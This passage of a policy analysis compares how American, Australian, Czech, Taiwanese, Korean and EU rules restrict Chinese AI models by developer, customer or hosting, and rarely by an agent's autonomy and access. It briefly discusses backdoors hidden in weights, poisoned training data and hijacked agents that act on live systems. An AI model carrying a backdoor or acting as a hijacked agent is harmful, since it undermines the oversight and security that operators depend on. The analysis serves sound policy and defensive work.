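Dowden estimated that Britain's restrictions on Huawei would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Operators had to buy new equipment, send crews to masts and keep the network running while they worked. A company replacing an AI model can run the new one beside the old one, compare their answers and then redirect its requests. DoorDash could leave most of its Chinese models at once, which a phone company could hardly do with its antennas. Even DoorDash's slowest replacement, at about six months, is much shorter than the seven years British operators had, although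 a deadline for a national network does not show how fast one company could have acted.

Britain's reason for changing its mind also applies only partly to AI models. A network operator needs spare parts and software updates from its supplier, so restrictions on the supplier can alter equipment that officials have already examined. A downloaded model does not change unless its owner changes it. But a company that wants the next version is in much the same position as Britain was with Huawei's redesigned products, since its knowledge of the old version may be of little use in judging the new one.

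Models most resemble installed equipment when companies build them into other products. A carrier knows which masts have Huawei radios, but a Cursor customer in March 2026 had no such list of the models inside its tools. Some models also run inside devices that manufacturers rarely update, such as factory controllers. Replacing a model in one of these devices could require a technician's visit, as replacing a radio does.

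Britain's cap is a useful idea even for models that are easy to replace. If one model handles 35 percent of a company's support tickets and must be withdrawn, the remaining models must handle about 54 percent more tickets. If it handles 90 percent, they must handle ten times as many as before. The cap would also keep the alternatives in daily use, so the company would already know how well they work.

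## Which official rules and procurement guidance already distinguish between uses

Britain restricted Huawei's equipment according to what it did in a network. Official rules on AI models rarely work this way. Rules aimed at Chinese models mostly depend on who uses the model or where it runs, while rules based on how much an AI system does on its own apply equally to models from every country.

### American warnings and recommendations

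In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, of copying American models' abilities on an industrial scale. The agencies say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the developers sent millions of requests to models such as Claude and GPT through resellers and shared premium accounts, then trained their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation.

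The advisory is not binding, and the three immediate actions it recommends are for American AI companies: watching for suspicious accounts, subtly changing the answers those accounts receive, and sharing what they learn with each other. None of this helps a hospital decide whether to run Qwen offline. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that American developers can quietly send suspected copiers to weaker models. If they did so widely, the next Chinese models might reason less well, but buyers could detect this by testing.

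Copying doesn't make a backdoor more likely either. A complaint about copying concerns the developer's conduct, so it applies as much to a model that sorts invoices as to one that runs a power network. It could justify penalizing the developer or refusing to buy anything from it, but it doesn't help determine which uses need stricter limits. The advisory also makes a model's origin harder to define, because it alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

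The House chairmen's report, announced on November 20 (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026), proposes limits on use. It would prohibit Chinese-developed models in federal information systems and in work on federal contracts, extending the DeepSeek order to every Chinese developer. In critical infrastructure, it would remove them only from sensitive functions. Yeni Şafak reports that the 12 recommendations would also bar organizations from using federal cybersecurity grants to buy Chinese models.

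The federal part of the proposal depends on the customer. An engineering firm could use an offline copy of Qwen to translate equipment manuals for a private port, but not for a federal agency. The critical infrastructure part depends on the function, so it could come close to a tiered rule. If officials defined "sensitive functions" as opening valves or changing power network settings, they would ban the uses at level 5 of the scale described earlier. If they included everything a utility's security department does, they would also ban summaries of public security bulletins.

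The condition on grants could be easy to avoid. Many Chinese models are free to download, so a utility that uses one may not be buying anything. Officials would have to decide whether the ban also covers grant money that pays for the servers running the model.

These recommendations are not law, and the investigation did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak. The chairmen will also soon lose control of their committees, because Democrats won majorities in both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The effort may continue, since both parties have supported restrictions on Chinese AI. MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies* notes that Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the China committee, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act with Moolenaar.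 But if Congress doesn't pass that bill before the new members take office in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### How federal agencies may use and buy AI

#### The budget office's memoranda

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda that bind most federal agencies, except in their national security systems. One, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI and sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, their safety or critical infrastructure. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and give those it affects a way to appeal. If the agency can't do these things, it must stop using the system or get a waiver from its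 chief AI officer.

High impact is different from high autonomy. A model that recommends whose disability payments to stop can be high-impact even if an official signs every decision, while an agent that rearranges files on a test server all night probably isn't high-impact. The memorandum therefore covers one of the earlier hard cases, the model that summarizes asylum claims for officials who rely on its summaries. A rule based only on tools and passwords would miss that case. The memorandum covers coding agents less well, because an agent can hold valuable credentials without its output being the basis for any decision about a person.

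The memorandum applies these duties to Chinese and American models alike. The companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, does distinguish by origin, directing agencies to maximize their use of AI developed and produced in the United States. That preference is the same whether a system controls a dam or sorts mail.

#### The General Services Administration's contract clause

The federal rule that comes closest to addressing both a model's origin and its autonomy is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that many agencies use. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, after two drafts.

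GSA's March draft was almost a blanket ban on foreign AI. Contractors on its main purchasing programme would have had to use only "American AI Systems" and disclose every AI system they used in their work, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause For Schedule Contracts* (2026). That would have excluded Canadian and French models as well as Chinese ones. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that, after industry objected, GSA replaced the ban in June with a duty to maximize the use of models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate. Nvidia wanted GSA to go further. Its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

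The final clause partly follows Nvidia's principle. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies only when the government is buying a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It doesn't normally apply to a model that a contractor uses only in its own back office, even if some government data passes through the model.

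That exemption makes the clause much narrower than the DeepSeek order. If a contractor used a Chinese model to draft progress reports on a federal project, the GSA clause would probably not apply, whichever model the contractor chose. But using DeepSeek would probably violate the Homeland Security order, because contractors may not use DeepSeek's products in performing civilian agency contracts, according to The Legal 500. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a contractor outside the clause must still obey any other limits its contract places on government information.

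MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that, where the clause applies, contractors must maximize their use of systems that are developed and run in the United States and protected from foreign government control. They must also tell the government if anyone has modified a model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. A contractor that sold a product built on Qwen would probably have to report any training meant to satisfy Chinese censorship rules. Read literally, the same duty could apply to an American developer that changed its model to comply with European law.

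The clause also distinguishes between models by how open they are. A contractor doesn't have to pass the requirements on foreign control down to suppliers of fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. FedScoop reports that models with only open weights don't get this exception. The distinction makes sense if outsiders can confirm that the published training data is complete.

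A different part of the clause covers autonomy. The product must give the government reasonable means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability" for the contracted use. If the model works through intermediate steps, as an agent does, the product must give the government a summary of the steps it records, available both to users and in an audit trail. The summary would help investigators find out what a hijacked agent had done. However, the clause doesn't require anyone to approve an action before the agent takes it, and it doesn't bar any agent from having administrator credentials.

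GSA's clause therefore covers both origin and autonomy but does not connect them. The duty to record steps applies whether an agent is built on Claude or Kimi, and the preference for American systems is no stronger for an agent that can delete backups than for a chatbot that answers questions about parking.

Other parts of the clause are meant to keep a permitted use within its limits. Contractors must notify the government of changes to the model, which would make it harder for a supplier to swap models unnoticed. They must report security incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and the government can suspend a model at any time. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor may have to help pay to take the system out of service, up to 25 percent of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the contractor would owe at most $500,000, and an agency that had built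 much of its work around the model could spend more than that.

The clause binds contractors only through their contracts. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations in order to use it immediately, and says it will hold a formal rulemaking with public comment later.

### The Commerce Department's new rule covers chips

A Commerce Department rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19, 2026. The department's export-control bureau said the rule should stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries (BIS, 2026). The rule could slow the training of Chinese models, but it doesn't restrict what an American company can do with a Chinese model it has already downloaded.

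In this rule, the department combines a company's country with a particular use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that one licence requirement covers chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. A customer's Chinese nationality alone therefore doesn't trigger this requirement. A rule on models could similarly combine a list of countries with a threshold based on credentials or network access instead of computing power.

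The department has considered rules on Chinese models for more than a year. In July, The Decoder reported that the department had drafted some as early as the summer of 2025 to protect American supply chains, but that advisers who preferred lighter regulation had blocked them. Officials had since explored options including sanctions on Chinese AI labs and an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies that host their models. They appear to have taken neither step by late November. Because such an order would apply to hosting, it could leave out a company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines, whatever the model does.

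### Other governments

#### Australia

On February 4, 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs directed federal government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and devices and prevent anyone from installing them again. The direction is mandatory for departments and agencies under the government's protective security framework but doesn't apply to private companies or citizens' own phones.

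Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, called the government's approach "country-agnostic". The direction names a company rather than a country, so it doesn't cover Qwen or Kimi. But it is equally strict for every use. "Products" could easily include a downloaded copy of the weights, in which case an agency would have to remove an offline summarizer as well as an agent.

#### Czechia

The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, made a clearer distinction in July 2025, when it warned against DeepSeek's apps, website and programming interface. Its main reasons were how the company handles data and that Chinese law could compel it to cooperate with the state. Organizations regulated by Czech cyber security law, including operators of critical systems, must consider the warning in their risk assessments and respond to it. The warning doesn't itself ban DeepSeek, but the government separately prohibited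 DeepSeek's products in the state administration.

The agency exempted DeepSeek's open models from the Czech warning, provided that their code is fully available for inspection and they run locally without contacting servers connected to DeepSeek. Few other official texts treat a local copy of a Chinese model differently from the developer's online service.

Like Fedasiuk's proposed rule for contractors, the exemption protects against data loss but doesn't depend on what the model is allowed to do. Inspecting the code also does little to reveal a backdoor in the weights. A hospital could meet both conditions with an offline summarizer or with an agent that manages its servers, as long as the agent never contacted DeepSeek. The hospital would still have the same legal duty to manage that agent's risks as it would with an American one.

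#### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan acted a few days before Australia. On January 31, 2025, its Ministry of Digital Affairs said that government agencies and critical infrastructure should not use DeepSeek because it could send information outside Taiwan. Within days, Premier Cho Jung-tai announced a full ban in government agencies. The cabinet also objected to censorship in the model's answers, which could persist in an offline copy. Taiwan's rule depends on the developer and the kind of organization, so it applies equally to a power company's press summaries and its control room.

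South Korea responded mainly to how DeepSeek's service handled personal data. Several ministries, including defence and foreign affairs, blocked the service on work computers in February 2025. The Personal Information Protection Commission then had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app, although existing users could keep using it and the website stayed available. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' information, including the text of their prompts, to companies abroad without their consent. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

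The commission's power comes from a privacy law that also applies to American services, and DeepSeek could get its app restored by changing how it handled data. A restriction based on origin gives a Chinese developer no incentive to improve its data handling, because the company can't easily change its nationality. But the commission's remedy covered only data and didn't address what a self-hosted model should be allowed to do.

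#### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act grades uses in more detail than any of these measures. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring, examining asylum claims, and safety functions in power and water networks. The Act is binding, although its requirements take effect in stages. It applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the European Union, wherever they are based.

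Some of the Act's provisions are close to a scale of autonomy. A system in a high-risk field can be exempt from the strict requirements if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment, as long as it poses no significant risk and does not profile people. An asylum office that used a model to find and translate passages might qualify for this exemption. It would have a much weaker claim if officials decided cases from the model's summary alone. For systems that remain high-risk, the Act requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, context and level of autonomy.

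The Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models, wherever they are based, from providing some of the technical documentation required of other developers, as Cooley explains. They must still publish a summary of the content they used for training. This summary may help publishers learn whether a developer used their books, but it won't reveal whether the training data includes 250 poisoned documents.

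In January 2026 the European Commission separately proposed a new version of the Cybersecurity Act, which would let the European Union identify countries that pose a cybersecurity concern and restrict high-risk suppliers from them. The restrictions would focus on "key" assets in critical sectors such as energy, transport and health. The idea comes from the 5G toolbox, a set of voluntary advice on mobile networks that the proposal would make legally binding.

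The proposal considers both where a supplier comes from and what its equipment does. A Chinese supplier could be excluded from a power network's control system but still sell less sensitive equipment to the same company. The proposal covers information and communications technology in general, so it might also apply to AI models, but its approach does not measure autonomy. Regulators would still have to decide whether an AI agent becomes part of a key asset when someone gives it that asset's password. If they looked only at where the model is installed, they could miss an agent that controls a power network from an ordinary office computer.

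### Guidance for private buyers

Cooley advises companies to treat a model's foreign origin as part of their standard checks and not "as a bar to adoption". It recommends finding out who owns the developer, where the model was trained, and whether trade restrictions apply to either. It also suggests considering an additional national security review if a use involves sensitive, regulated or government-related data. This advice takes into account both origin and the sensitivity of the data, just as the earlier scale sets stricter conditions for level 2 than for level 1.

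The firm also tells companies to choose between running a model themselves and paying a provider to host it, depending on the data and their own abilities. A product for customers may need different licence terms from an internal tool. The firm recommends that people review a model's output and that companies scan any code the model writes. But the advice does not grade uses by the tools or credentials the model is given. A company could complete the checklist for a chatbot that reads contracts and reuse the result for an agent that edits them, because the model, its origin and the data would be the same.

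Technical guidance fills that gap, but it doesn't distinguish between models by country of origin. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used advice on software security, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It describes three causes: the model has tools it doesn't need, its tools have more permissions than they need, or it can take important actions without approval. OWASP recommends removing unnecessary tools and permissions, and having a person approve high-impact actions. These recommendations are close to the conditions for level 3.

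Singapore's government published similar advice in January 2026 in a voluntary framework for AI agents. The framework tells organizations to judge an agent's risk partly by its autonomy and by the tools and data it can reach, to limit these before deployment, and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. It shows that a government can include autonomy and access in official guidance before there is an agreed way to measure them. Like OWASP, Singapore lets buyers decide whether the developer's country calls for extra caution.

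### The measures compared

The last column of the table shows whether each measure would restrict an agent that runs servers more strictly than an offline summarizer if both used the same self-hosted Chinese model.

| Measure | Force and coverage | What sets its strictness | Stricter with the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order 2026-01 | Binds US civilian agencies and their contractors | Developer: DeepSeek | No |
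| Defence act, section 1532 | Binds the US defence department and its contractors | Country of origin; waivers depend on the purpose of the work | No |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill, for US executive agencies | Country of origin; exceptions depend on the purpose of the work | No |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | Advice to American AI companies | Sets no limits on use | No |
| House chairmen's report | Recommendations to the US government | Origin and customer; function in critical infrastructure | Not in federal work; probably in critical infrastructure |
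| OMB memoranda | Bind most US agencies | Impact on rights and safety; general preference for American AI | Only if its impact is higher |
| GSA clause | Binds contractors that sell language models through GSA contracts | Government data; preference for American AI | Slightly: it must report its recorded steps |
| Australian direction | Binds federal government bodies | Developer: DeepSeek | No |
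| Czech warning | Regulated organizations must respond to it | Developer and hosting | No: both are exempt if they run locally |
| Taiwanese ban | Government agencies; advice extends to critical infrastructure | Developer and type of user | No |
| South Korean measures | Ministries' own blocks; privacy ruling on DeepSeek's app | Hosting and handling of personal data | No |
| EU AI Act | Binding, in stages, on companies that sell or use AI in the EU | Function; oversight also depends on autonomy | Yes, if it is high-risk |
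| EU cybersecurity proposal | Would bind operators in critical sectors | Supplier's country and the importance of the asset | Probably, if it controls a key asset |
| Cooley's checklist | Advice to private companies | Sensitivity of the data, hosting and licence | Only if its data is more sensitive |
| OWASP's list | Advice to software developers | Tools, permissions and autonomy | Yes |
| Singapore's framework | Advice to organizations that use agents | Autonomy and access | Yes |

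### Common and rare distinctions

The most common distinction is between the government and everyone else, partly because a government has more legal power over what its own departments install than over what private businesses install. But as with Senator Cotton's proposal, the type of customer is a poor guide to how dangerous a use is.

Rules also commonly distinguish between uses by how the model is hosted, though not always explicitly. Before the Homeland Security order, American agencies mostly responded to DeepSeek by blocking its website. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* reports that the Agriculture Department blocked it along with other public AI sites, using Microsoft's risk ratings. The Transportation Department at first had trouble finding all the addresses it needed to block. A website block protects against an employee pasting a confidential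 memo into the app, but not against a contractor's product that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server. The Czech agency stated this distinction openly, while the Homeland Security order dropped it by requiring agencies to remove products built with DeepSeek as well.

The American measures often make exceptions for research, but these depend on the purpose of the work. A careful exception would also specify where the researcher may run the model and what the model may access.

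Autonomy and access to tools are much less common criteria. They appear in the AI Act's provisions on human oversight, GSA's rule on recorded steps, and the advice from OWASP and Singapore. All of these apply to models from any country, although GSA's clause includes a separate preference for American ones.

No measure in the table tightens its restrictions on a foreign model as the model's autonomy and access increase. The European cybersecurity proposal and the House chairmen's plan for critical infrastructure come closest, because both consider a supplier's country together with the function it would serve. Other rules of this kind may exist, since the table leaves out American states, several of which restrict DeepSeek on government devices, as well as most other countries and companies' internal policies. The House Homeland Security Committee's copy of the chairmen's report also lists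 a classified annex.

Even when several of these rules apply to the same organization, together they don't restrict foreign models more strictly for more dangerous uses. A civilian agency that wants to use Qwen, which the DeepSeek order doesn't name, faces a general preference for American AI when it buys a product. If the use is high-impact, the agency also has to test and monitor the system, but it would have to do the same with Claude. The extra burden of choosing Qwen is therefore the same for a harmless use as for a dangerous one. In the earlier illustrative figures, though, the extra expected loss from choosing the foreign model rose from $75 a year for the summarizer to $3.6 million for the infrastructure agent.

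The gap may exist partly because different officials write the two kinds of rule. Supply-chain officials usually decide whether to trust a company before anyone buys its product, so they may not know which passwords the product will be given. Officials who regulate the use of AI know more about what the AI will be used for but have no particular reason to ask who trained the model.

GSA's clause already requires contractors to disclose foreign governments' influence on a model, so a small change could connect that disclosure to how the model is used. When a contractor discloses such influence, GSA could require a person to approve each action the model takes outside a test environment. This would prevent an agent from changing live systems unsupervised but would not affect an offline summarizer, which takes no such actions. GSA would have to limit the condition to governments it distrusts,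 because otherwise it would also apply to an American model adjusted for European law.
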